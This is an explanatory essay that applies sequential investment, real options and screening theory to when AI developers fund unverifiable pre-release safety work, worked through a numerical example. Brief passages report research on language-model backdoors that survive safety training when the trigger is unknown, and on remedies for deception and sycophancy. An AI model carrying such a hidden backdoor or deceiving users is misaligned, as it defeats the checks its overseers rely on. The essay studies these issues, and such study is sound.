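# When should an AI developer fund safety work that outsiders cannot verify before a release? Lessons from sequential investment, real options and screening

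## The decision, the release gate and what "unverifiable" means

A company that has trained an AI model must decide when to release it, in what form, and how much to spend beforehand on making it safer. Safety work includes looking for dangerous behaviour, training the model to avoid it, and building filters against misuse. This work takes money and time, and nobody knows in advance whether a particular method will succeed. Much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who have no dealings with the company. Regulators, customers and courts can check only part of what the company did.

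Economists have studied these difficulties one at a time. Sequential investment theory covers projects that a firm funds in stages and stops if the prospects turn poor. Real options theory is about the value of waiting before an irreversible step. Screening theory explains how to sort good candidates from bad ones without seeing their quality, and the theory of incomplete contracts covers investment that cannot be written into an enforceable contract. No single paper combines these theories into an account of an AI release. Building one starts with setting out the order of events and defining the terms, which these literatures sometimes use in several senses.

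### From pilot to release

The developer can begin with a pilot, a cheap first stage of safety work that shows whether a method is worth funding in full. If the pilot goes well, the developer can pay for the full programme, a costly second stage that applies the method to the model before release. The model then reaches a release gate, where someone uses the evidence about its safety to decide whether to release it, hold it back or send it for more work.

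Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call choices of this sort "go/no-go decisions" and describe how many companies in other industries make them. The companies compare an estimate of the risk with a limit they fixed beforehand, add safety measures if the estimate is too high, and then compare again. So one model may come to the gate several times. The gatekeeper can be the developer's own management, a regulator or a large customer. It matters a good deal which, because management can read the accounts and question the engineers, while regulators and customers mostly cannot.

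Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, modelled a project that a firm pays for in stages, can stop at any point, and benefits from only at the end. In one of their examples, an oil firm uses a seismographic test to help decide whether to build a rig. The test is fairly cheap and does not affect the oil in the ground. A safety pilot is similarly valuable only because its result can change what the developer does, since the pilot itself does not make any model safer.

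Roberts and Weitzman also separate ordinary research and development, where the firm gets nothing until it has finished every stage, from exploration and product launches, where it can stop investigating at any time and go ahead with what it has. An AI release has features of both. The safety programme yields no safety until it is complete, but the developer can skip it and sell the model anyway, which is the reason for a release gate.

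Whatever the developer pays for a pilot is a sunk cost, which it cannot get back by changing its mind, like the price of a non-refundable train ticket. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives advertising as a business example and notes that even new office computers are partly sunk, since they resell for well below their purchase price. Irreversibility is a property of an act. Cutting down an old tree is irreversible, however much or little it costs. In Pindyck's setting, sunk costs and irreversibility go together, because a firm that builds a steel plant and regrets it cannot recover the money. In an AI release, the sunk cost is the safety spending, but the step the developer may be unable to take back is the release, and nobody can undo the harm afterwards.

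Some forms of release are harder to reverse than others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists controls that a developer keeps while it hosts the model itself, such as monitoring use, revoking access, updating the safeguards or discontinuing the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes intermediate forms, including researcher-only access and staged release, in which the developer opens access gradually and monitors the effects at each step.

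### Three quantities that go by the name of "threshold"

The trigger value is the project value above which going ahead is better than waiting. The idea goes back to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), which examines when a firm should make an irreversible investment if its benefits and cost both change unpredictably. Going ahead gives up the chance to decide later with more information, so a project must do more than cover its cost to justify investing now. In the paper's simulations with reasonable inputs, the firm did best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. The trigger value is a sum of money that the decision-maker calculates for itself.

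Minimum effective spending is the amount below which a safety measure achieves nothing, just as half a bridge carries no traffic. The method determines this amount, so neither the developer nor the regulator can change it by bargaining. They may not know what it is until someone has tried the method.

The pass mark is the score or standard that a model or developer must reach at the gate, and whoever runs the gate chooses it. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In AI policy, "threshold" usually means this kind of standard. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds (limits on the likelihood and severity of harm), capability thresholds (limits on what a model can do) and compute thresholds (limits on the computation used to train it). A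 model that exceeds any of these needs further scrutiny or extra safety measures.

A gatekeeper can have good reason to use a simple pass-or-fail rule. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) proves that such a rule is the best one available when candidates can pay to improve themselves. The proof requires that the cost of improving rises ever more steeply and that the gatekeeper's own bar lies in the upper tail of the candidates' starting quality. It also assumes that the gatekeeper can base the decision on each candidate's quality after improvement. The paper leaves to later work the case where candidates can also falsify their results.

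That case is the worrying one for AI. A developer can spend more than the minimum and still miss the pass mark. It can also pass on far less than the minimum through imitation, which is cheap work that produces the evidence a gatekeeper wants without the safety that evidence is meant to show. Raising the pass mark may then lead developers to imitate better without making their systems any safer.

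### Screening

Screening means sorting people or products whose quality one cannot see, either with a test, such as a driving test, or through the choices that people make. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, explains how insurance can sort by choice. An insurer that cannot tell its low-risk customers from its high-risk ones offers two policies. One gives full cover at a high premium, and the other is cheaper but has a deductible, the part of any loss that the customer bears. People who expect few losses take the cheaper policy. High-risk customers would also like the low premium, but the deductible is just large enough to put them off, so each customer's choice of policy reveals their risk.

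The same background paper covers signalling, in which the side with the information moves first. In Michael Spence's account of the job market, able workers acquire a costly education to show employers their ability, even if education adds nothing to their productivity. This works only if education costs able workers sufficiently less than it costs other workers. Similarly, at a release gate, safety evidence separates safe models from unsafe ones only to the extent that it is harder or more expensive to produce for an unsafe model.

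### Observable and verifiable

A fact is observable if another party can see it, even if nobody can prove it. It is verifiable if someone can prove it to a court, a regulator or another outsider, so that a rule or contract can depend on it. Two flatmates may both know which of them does the cleaning, but neither could prove it to a judge, so a lease clause that lowered the rent for whoever cleans more would be useless. Their rent payments are verifiable because the bank has records.

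In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) gives a research example close to the AI case. A research unit works on an invention for a client, who cannot see how much effort it makes. That effort determines the probability of success. Afterwards, both sides can see whether the invention is valuable to the client or worthless. If a court could verify this too, a contract could pay the researchers for success. Otherwise, the client can act as if the invention were worthless, and the court cannot tell whether it is.

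Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, argue that the parties may be unable to describe events in enough detail for an outsider to verify later which of them occurred. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) adds that a court may be unable to verify even an action that the parties could describe in advance and that both observed.

Economists have arguably made too much of facts that the parties can observe but a court cannot verify. Tirole points to results showing that when several parties have all seen a fact, a suitable procedure for collecting their reports can generally get them to report it truthfully, so the court's ignorance need not be an obstacle. If that is right, the harder problem is hidden investment, meaning spending or effort that the party setting the rule cannot observe at all.

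Some parts of AI safety work are easier to verify than others. Outsiders can verify the date of a release, but nearly the only people who can observe how thoroughly a team searched a model for dangerous behaviour are the colleagues who worked alongside it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often rely on internal proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for third parties to verify even whether a model has crossed a threshold that the company itself published. "Unverifiable" can therefore refer to what the developer spent and did, or to how safe the model became. An outsider who could verify the model's safety would have little need to inspect the spending.

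### A running example

The numbers below are illustrative, and no company's accounts lie behind them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Item | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Value of release to the developer | 1,000 |
| Chance of a hidden flaw without the full programme | 10% |
| Harm from a flawed release | 6,000 |
| Developer's share of that harm | λ, between 0 and 1 |
| Cost of the pilot | 10 |
| Chance that the pilot shows the method works | 40% |
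| Cost of the full programme, and its minimum effective spending | 100 |
| Chance of a flaw after the full programme, if the method works | 2% |

If the pilot fails, the developer releases the model as it is. The harm of 6,000 million dollars is large but plausible in scale. It is six times the one billion dollars above which California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, counts damage as catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons in more detail. They multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success, then scale the total according to how openly the developer releases the model. The example here is simpler, with one flaw and one sum of damage.

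Without the programme the expected harm is 10% of 6,000, or 600. After a programme that works it is 2% of 6,000, or 120. The programme therefore prevents

600 − 120 = 480

of expected harm. The developer pays only the fraction λ of any damage, so its own saving is 480λ. The remaining 480(1 − λ) goes to people outside the company, who have no part in the decision.

Suppose the pilot has succeeded and the developer is deciding whether to spend 100 on the full programme. The programme's net gain to everyone combined is 380. A developer that bears a share λ of the harm gains 480λ − 100, which is positive only if λ is above roughly 0.21. A developer that bears half the harm saves 240 and funds the programme. One that bears a tenth saves 48 and declines, although the programme is worth nearly five times its cost. Both would release the model even without the safety work, because that release is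 worth 1,000 − 600λ to them, which is at least 400. On these numbers, the conflict of interest is over whether to do the safety work before release, not whether to release the model at all.

λ is probably well below 1. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a textbook market failure in which many of the potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Factors other than liability can also raise λ. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to competing businesses and suffers no liability or loss of reputation when its model misbehaves. The provider still has some reason to invest, because its customers bear the cost of accidents and will pay more for a safer model. It may still invest too little, since the fees do not fully compensate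 it for the surplus that its safety work creates. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. The incentive should be weaker when the victims have no connection to the provider or its customers.

A low λ does not mean that every developer is too eager to release, because the term 480λ captures only the harm side of the decision. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A laboratory may release a model's weights too freely when that wins it users or hurts a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on others. It may also restrict access more than society would want, because restriction protects its subscription revenue.

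A rule obliging the developer to run the full programme whenever the pilot succeeds is the obvious way to secure the 380 at stake, but it depends on someone being able to check that the work took place. If nobody can, a developer with a λ of 0.1 gains 52 by pretending, before the cost of the pretence, because it keeps the 100 and bears an extra 48 in expected damage. Events are unlikely to expose the pretence. A release turns out harmless 98% of the time after the real programme and 90% of the time without it, so an uneventful release is very weak evidence that anyone did the work.

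## Funding in stages when the work itself brings information

In the running example, a developer that bears half the harm (λ = 0.5) will pay for the full programme once a pilot has succeeded. Before any pilot, the method it has picked has only a 40% chance of working. Suppose the developer had to decide at that point whether to spend the whole 100, and that the programme achieves nothing if the method fails. The programme would then prevent 192 of harm on average (40% of 480), for a net benefit of 92 to everyone combined. The developer's own saving would be 192λ, which covers the cost only if λ is at least about 0.52, so at λ = 0.5 it would narrowly decline.

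Now let the developer run the pilot first and pay for the programme only if the pilot succeeds. This plan is worth

−10 + 40% × (480 − 100) = 142

The pilot adds 50 because it costs 10 and avoids wasting 100 in six cases out of ten. In the developer's own calculation, 480λ replaces 480, and the total is positive when λ exceeds 0.26.

| Decision | Net gain to everyone | λ above which the developer pays |
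| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole programme, no pilot | 92 | 0.52 |
| Pilot, then programme if it succeeds | 142 | 0.26 |
| Programme, after a successful pilot | 380 | 0.21 |

A developer with a λ between 0.21 and 0.26 would act on a successful pilot but wouldn't pay to run the pilot itself. At λ = 0.23, for instance, the developer expects to gain about 4 from a pilot that costs 10. A grant of 6 or 7 would be enough to start a plan worth 142 to society.

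Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, made a similar case for subsidising American trials of liquid fuel from coal. They thought the government should ask whether the fuels looked promising enough to justify a further look, rather than whether to launch a crash programme. They favoured a subsidy because a pioneering firm pays for the whole experiment, while the rest of the industry also learns from it. A developer that publishes a safety pilot likewise pays for work that others learn from, so developers may run too few such pilots even where λ is high.

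### A rule for many stages

Roberts and Weitzman extend this reasoning to a long series of stages in a fixed order, where the benefit comes only at the end. The firm learns a little more about that benefit at every stage, so its estimate moves up or down and becomes less uncertain.

Let μ be the benefit the firm expects on completion, σ the standard deviation of that estimate (roughly, how far out it is likely to be), and C the expected cost of all the remaining stages. The firm should carry on if and only if

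C ≤ σ φ(μ/σ) / (1 − Φ(μ/σ))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The right-hand side is the average of all outcomes above μ on a bell curve with its centre at zero and a standard deviation of σ. It rises with μ, so for any C and σ there is a cutoff, and the firm stops if μ falls below it.

Weitzman and colleagues admit that the formula has no simple intuitive explanation, but the proof is easy to outline. Roberts and Weitzman treat the estimate μ as a random walk. At the cutoff, the right to continue is worth nothing. Its value must also level off smoothly as it reaches zero, because otherwise the firm would do better with a different cutoff. Doubling every sum of money doubles the project's value without changing the decision, so the cutoff must be a fixed multiple of the remaining cost. Solving for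 that multiple gives the rule.

If C is 100 and σ is 50, the cutoff is about 79, so the firm should begin work that it expects to cost 100 even if it expects a benefit of only 80. If σ is 125, the cutoff is about zero, and work with no expected benefit can merit funding. The cutoff is below the cost because the firm can stop early when the news is bad and finish only when it is good. The cutoff falls as σ rises because the good outcomes are better when the benefit is more uncertain. If μ is 100, a firm that had to commit to the whole project would expect to break even. By Roberts and Weitzman's formula for a project's value, the right to stop makes the same project worth about 7 at σ = 50 and about 30 at σ = 125.

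The cutoff changes as the work proceeds. When σ is 50, a half-finished project has a remaining cost of 50 and needs an expected benefit of only 39, so average results are enough to keep it going. But for a very uncertain project, with σ at 200, the cutoff starts at about −104 and rises to −52 by the halfway point, so a project that barely met the cutoff at the start continues only if its results are better than expected.

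Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to synthetic fuel, with a subsidy of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. They found that the government should have kept paying as long as it expected the fuel to cost at most $11 a barrel more than imported oil.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that beliefs about the benefit follow a bell curve. Roberts and Weitzman show that this is reasonable if news arrives in small pieces and the firm knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove. A sudden breakthrough or setback violates this assumption. The pilot in the running example can only end in a breakthrough or a setback, so its value has to come from the direct calculation above, not the formula.

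The standard deviation must also shrink in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman chose this assumption partly because it gives a neat answer and partly because so little was known about how research reduces uncertainty. Their counterexample is a new aircraft, where wind-tunnel tests on small models remove much of the uncertainty for a small part of the cost. In such cases, the firm should be very lenient at the start and stricter later. Safety pilots probably belong in this class, if they are informative at all. If the firm can choose the order of the stages, it should begin with those that give the most information per dollar.

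The rule also assumes that the firm reviews the project continuously. Weitzman and colleagues suspect that three or four stopping points do nearly as well. If so, a developer would not need to review the project every week. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, study a firm that learns faster the more it has already invested, and find conditions under which investing gradually is best. In the running example, the developer could learn gradually in this way, but it would get no protection until it had spent 100, the programme's minimum effective spending.

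### When the firm can skip the research

Roberts and Weitzman have a second version of their model for projects that, like an AI release, can go ahead before the research is finished. It has two cutoffs, equally far above and below zero. The firm goes ahead if μ is above the upper one, drops the project if μ is below the lower one, and pays for more research in between. Research is worthwhile while

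C ≤ σ φ(m/σ) / (2Φ(m/σ) − 1)

where m is the distance of μ from zero. With C = 100, that means a μ within about 12 of zero if σ is 50, and within about 70 if σ is 125.

At σ = 50, a firm with a project whose expected benefit is 80 does more research if it must finish the research before it can benefit, and none if it can go ahead at once. A release gate that developers can't bypass makes optional research compulsory for a project, even if it looks good.

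A low λ makes the problem worse by raising the developer's expected net benefit from release, which moves μ towards or past the upper cutoff. It also makes the developer less uncertain about that benefit, because most of the uncertainty about the model concerns harm to other people. Both effects lead the developer to stop testing sooner than society would want.

Researchers have applied some of this theory to testing language models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) treats model evaluation as a stopping problem, in which the evaluator should stop collecting results once an estimate is precise enough and shift the effort to rare events and the limits of a model's abilities. Choosing when to stop matters because a single task in some AI agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

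### Uncertainty about the cost

In Roberts and Weitzman's model, the uncertainty that matters is about the project's benefit. Uncertainty about running costs does not affect their rule, because a firm cannot learn about future costs from those it has already paid. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, studies the reverse case, where the firm knows what the finished project will be worth but not what it will cost to finish.

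Some uncertainty about a project's cost is technical, meaning that only doing the work can resolve it. In Pindyck's example, a project is worth $2.80 when complete, and its first phase costs $1. That phase has an even chance of completing the project; otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is needed. The expected cost of finishing the project is therefore $3, more than it is worth. But the firm can stop if the second phase proves necessary, so it can spend $1 for an even chance at $2.80, an expected gain of 40 cents.

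If the firm ignores interest, the general rule is to invest as long as the expected remaining cost K satisfies

K ≤ (1 + β²/2) V

where V is the value of the finished project and β measures the technical uncertainty. Pindyck relates β to the spread of the total cost. A standard deviation of 25% of the expected cost lets the firm begin with an expected cost about 6% above the project's value. At 50% the margin is 20%, and at 100% it is 50%. Pindyck regards 25% to 50% as ordinary for large projects and expects some research programmes to be far more uncertain.

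In the running example, suppose the pilot has succeeded and the cost of the full programme has a standard deviation of 50. The developer should start if 1.2 × 480λ is at least 100, so the minimum λ falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The effect is fairly small, and it disappears if the developer can't stop halfway.

Input-cost uncertainty gives a firm a reason to wait, because it concerns prices and regulations that change whether or not the firm is investing. If a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next period with equal probability, investing now gains 20 cents, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls gains 60 cents on average. The firm learns the new cost by waiting, but waiting does not give it any information about technical uncertainty.

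A later version of the paper applies both ideas to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, when a kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an expected cost of $1,435. Pindyck calculates that, without uncertainty, building made financial sense as long as the expected cost was below $1,550. Technical uncertainty alone raises that limit to between $1,609 and $1,881, depending on its size. Adding input-cost uncertainty lowers the limit to below $1,300 at the low end of Pindyck's estimates and below $900 at the high end. At the high end, it would have made sense to stop work on plants that were 40% complete.

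Most of that input-cost uncertainty came from unpredictable changes in regulation. AI safety work has both technical and input-cost uncertainty. How many rounds of testing and retraining a model will need is a technical uncertainty. The price of computing power adds input-cost uncertainty, and so does a pass mark that the regulator keeps revising. If the nuclear case is any guide, a demanding pass mark that stays fixed may discourage safety work less than a moderate one that changes every few months.

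### Do pilots predict results at full scale?

The figure of 142 assumes that every method that works in the pilot also works in the full programme. If only half of them do, the staged plan is worth 46, and the developer will again fund the pilot only if λ is at least 0.52. If fewer than about a quarter do, the plan is not worth starting for anyone.

A pilot can also wrongly reject a method that works. If 40% of methods work and the pilot rejects a third of those, the staged plan does no better than paying for the full programme without a pilot. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* makes a related point about noisy signals, which is that under some conditions, greater uncertainty makes it better to commit to an investment than to stay flexible.

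Recent evidence on how well the results of safety pilots carry over is mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with feedback from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. On two small open models, human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. The AI researchers closed 97%, for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the AI researchers' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way. Still, the experiment shows how a pilot can mislead, because a nearly perfect and inexpensive result on small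 models did not carry over to a production model.

A follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026 was more encouraging. Claude searched for remedies for ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the remedies still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had practised on. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That run provides little evidence about whether remedies transfer from small models to large ones, because the search took place on the large one. But it may be the more important result, because a developer that can run a pilot on the real model in 60 hours can avoid much of the problem of scale. Anthropic did not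 test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The most confident claim comes from *Position* (2025), which proposes that laboratories should have to release small versions of their large models for safety research. It cites work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Vectors learned on small models and translated to larger ones typically came within 5–10% of the success of vectors made for the larger models. This is good evidence for one technique but weaker evidence for safety work in general, where the direction of the effect depends on the risk.

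*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects earlier findings on how safety varies with model size, and these differ considerably. Hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger, were hardest to train away in the largest models, but larger models were better at judging how likely their answers were to be right. Canale also measured how the computation needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with model size, using open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It hardly changed for false answers. It grew roughly with the square root of model size for risky stated attitudes, though faster among the larger models. The result for sycophancy was inconclusive.

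Canale then proves that if the total effort is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, a trend fitted to small models underestimates the growth at large scale, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. Suppose that on a small model, 90% of the effort goes to a problem that grows as size to the power 0.5, and 10% to one that grows as size to the power 1.2. Extending the initial trend to a model 100 times larger predicts about 14 times the effort, but the true figure is 34 times. A developer that budgets from the pilot would provide less than half the minimum effective spending.

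A pilot on artificial flaws is also likely to overstate how well a method works if the team knows what it is looking for. Canale could remove a planted backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples when the trigger was known, but the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes when safety training was done without knowing the trigger.

Even a pilot whose results carry over perfectly measures only test scores, whereas the 480 in the running example is a reduction in expected harm. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and limit the delay to a year, but no policy can do both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate. Gan also does not find that learning first is always best. Research done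 later, with more capable models, may achieve more, but it cannot protect against hazards that come before it.

### Will the developer act on the result?

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, takes three conditions for a staged investment to count as an option from the management literature: a credible right to take the next step, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision later on. A developer that has already announced its launch date does not meet the third condition. It may run the pilot and learn that the method works, but it has no time left for the full programme.

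The conditions come from Adner and Levinthal (2004), who argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that investing in stages does not by itself create an option. They worry that exploration changes the choices available. An oil firm that finds a dry well knows it has failed, but a research team whose method fails can propose a variant, a different model to try it on or a new use for what it has learned, so there may never be a clear moment to stop. A firm can set strict criteria for abandoning work, but it will then throw away some useful discoveries. In a reply to critics, Adner and Levinthal distinguish an investment that gives access to a follow-on project specified in advance from an experiment that turns up new projects. Real options theory suits a pilot of a named method for a named model much better than it suits open-ended safety research.

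Money already spent also affects the decision. In *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, Adner (2007) describes "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs, which could arise in the running example. A programme that works saves a developer with a λ of 0.15 only 72, so the developer would not start one for 100. If it has already spent 50, however, it will pay the other 50 to finish. Early spending may therefore do more than a promise to keep a reluctant developer from abandoning its programme.

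Advance commitments reduce the value of the option to stop after the pilot. In Roberts and Weitzman's model, the firm pays for each stage only when it reaches it. *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) drops this assumption and gives AI as an example, since firms must secure data centres, training data and safety infrastructure before they develop a model. If the developer has to commit 50 of the 100 before it sees the pilot's result, the staged plan is worth 112 instead of 142, and the λ it needs rises from 0.26 to 0.42. If it has to commit more than about 83 in advance, the pilot is no longer worth its cost.

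Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reach the idea of staged funding through safety engineering. They worked through the case of an imaginary robotics company that wants to use a bought-in AI coding agent. The team first asked whether to deploy the agent, but could not make an adequate safety case, so they asked instead whether to fund more safety work. At a project gate review, the head of product development would decide whether to pay for more safety controls and evidence, based on whether the company was confident enough that it could control the risk at a reasonable cost. The decision on deployment would come at a later gate.

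This is very close to Roberts and Weitzman's question of whether to fund the next stage, and it likewise lets reviewers approve a modest amount of work without having to believe that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues also class halting the safety work as reversible, since the company can resume it.

In their case, halting the safety work leaves the coding agent undeployed, whereas the developer in the running example releases its model even when the pilot fails. In the theory of staged investment, a firm that stops loses what it has spent, and nothing more happens. When an AI developer stops the safety work, the release may still go ahead unless the gate also blocks it. A developer that dislikes what it might learn could also skip the pilot or misreport the result.

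## Waiting, and the fact that a release cannot be undone

A developer has to pay for what it learns from a pilot. It can learn other things, such as a method published by another laboratory, without spending anything. A firm that can learn by waiting has a reason to delay any step it cannot undo.

Pindyck illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now gains $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises gains $386. But waiting costs the firm a year of sales, and if the factory cost less than $642, that loss would outweigh the benefit of waiting and the firm should build at once.

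### The trigger value

McDonald and Siegel replace the single price change with a value that changes continuously. A firm can pay a fixed cost K at any time for a project worth V. This value follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random path on which percentage changes are unpredictable and the range of possible values widens with time. The firm knows the current V, and its best plan is to choose a trigger value V* and invest as soon as V reaches it.

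A higher trigger means a larger gain, V* − K, but a longer wait for it, and the project may never get there. On this kind of path, a dollar that the firm will receive when the value first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^α today, where α is a number greater than 1. The whole plan is therefore worth

(V* − K) × (V/V*)^α

Raising the trigger by 1% increases the gain by V*/(V* − K) percent and reduces today's value of each dollar of that gain by α percent. At the best trigger these effects cancel out, so V*/(V* − K) = α. Rearranging gives

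V* = αK/(α − 1)

α is the percentage of present value that the firm loses by waiting for the project's value to rise by another 1%. If α is 2, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If α is 11, the firm loses more by waiting, so it should invest once the project is worth 10% more than its cost.

Three quantities determine α: the interest rate r, the volatility σ (now the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V), and the rate δ at which the firm loses income by not yet owning the project. For an apartment building, δ is the rent as a fraction of the building's value. The formula is

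α = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

With r at 2%, δ at 6% and σ at 20%, α is about 3.3 and the trigger is 1.43 times the cost. A dollar payable when the project has doubled in value is worth about ten cents today. Higher volatility lowers α and raises the trigger, because a firm that waits can invest if the value rises and decline to invest if it falls. A higher δ raises α and lowers the trigger. If δ were zero, the firm would never invest, since it would lose nothing by waiting.

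McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose value may suddenly drop to zero, for example because a competitor launches something better. A higher chance of such a drop lowers the trigger in the same way as a higher interest rate does.

### When the work takes time

The formula assumes that the firm owns the finished project as soon as it pays. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, study projects such as mines and new aircraft, which take years and earn nothing until they are complete. The firm can spend only a limited amount each year, and each payment buys the right to make the next one. It can pause at any time and resume later at no extra cost.

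In the main example, a project needs $6 million, spent at no more than $1 million a year. With the same r, δ and σ as above, the present value of that spending is $5.65 million, but the firm should start only when a finished project would be worth at least $11.02 million today. If volatility doubles to 40%, this threshold rises to $24.53 million.

Only part of that gap reflects the value of waiting. The project takes six years to finish, and the firm misses its earnings in the meantime. Once Majd and Pindyck deduct those earnings, the trigger of 11.02 falls to 7.69, which is 36% above the cost, and the trigger of 24.53 falls to 17.11, about three times the cost. These adjusted triggers are fairer measures of how far uncertainty should hold the firm back.

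The trigger falls as the work proceeds because money already spent no longer counts. It is 5.21 with $3 million left to spend and 1.82 with $1 million left. A firm that started at a value of 11.02 may still have to pause halfway if the value drops sharply.

Majd and Pindyck's firm should wait until the project is worth far more than it costs, whereas Roberts and Weitzman's can begin even when the expected benefit is below the cost. Uncertainty makes the project more valuable in both models, but it justifies starting sooner only in Roberts and Weitzman's, where the firm learns only by spending and waiting teaches it nothing. In Majd and Pindyck's model, uncertainty is a reason to demand a higher value before starting. The firm sees the project's value change whether or not it builds, so spending teaches it nothing and gives up the chance to react to those changes.

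AI safety work involves both kinds of news, so a developer has reason to run the pilot early but delay the expensive full programme. In the running example, a developer that applied the factor of 1.43 after a successful pilot would wait until 480λ reached 143 instead of 100, which would raise the λ it needs from 0.21 to 0.30. The factor comes from an illustrative investment project, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

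### Which act is the developer waiting to take?

A developer that postpones the programme must either postpone the release too or release the model without the programme. The trigger value is not a useful guide until it is clear whether the developer is postponing both or only the programme.

McDonald and Siegel open their paper with a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would damage the ecology beyond repair, whereas the government can reverse a decision to defer it at any time. They conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including lost recreation, by a certain margin. Releasing model weights is similar, because the developer can always publish them later but can't retrieve them once they are out.

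Environmental economists had studied this asymmetry for some years. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed whether to develop wild land when the value of preserving it is uncertain and people may learn more about it later. They showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should give preservation some extra weight, because it keeps the choice open in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher called this extra weight quasi-option value.

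Their proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The original result applies fairly directly to publishing weights, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice.

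Quasi-option value differs from the option value in McDonald and Siegel's model. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows the difference with another example of a widget factory, which costs 1,600. A widget's price is 200 now and will be either 100 or 300 from next year.

| Plan | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Build now | 600 |
| Commit now to building next year, whatever the price | 545 |
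| Wait, see the price, then decide | 773 |

The freedom to wait is worth 173, the difference between 773 and 600. Quasi-option value is about 227, the difference between 773 and 545, and it measures what the news is worth to someone who will wait anyway. The 2015 paper recommends the first measure for practical decisions. The second is also useful at a release gate, because a gate often imposes a delay regardless, and quasi-option value then measures the benefit of having evidence when the delay ends.

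Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, weighs two irreversibilities against each other, the sunk costs of a regulation and the "sunk benefits" of avoided damage. A power company that has installed scrubbers on its chimneys cannot get the money back if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring them. But if the pollution proves harmful, nobody can restore the ecosystem, which is a reason to require them now. The government can't keep both options open, because the pollution continues while it waits.

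An AI developer that has not released its model can avoid the conflict that Pindyck describes. As long as it neither spends nor releases, it keeps its money and the public is safe from the model, though it loses the income from the release and its customers lose the use of the model. The conflict returns once the developer has fixed its launch date, because waiting to spend then means releasing without protection. Sunk costs are a reason to wait, while irreversible harm is a reason to spend now. In the running example the second reason is much stronger, since the money at risk is 100 and the expected harm that the programme prevents is 480.

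The developer may not see it that way, because a delay costs it money directly. Suppose the full programme delayed the release long enough to lose the developer 100 in income. After a successful pilot, the developer would then need a λ of 0.42 instead of 0.21.

### What the right to withhold is worth

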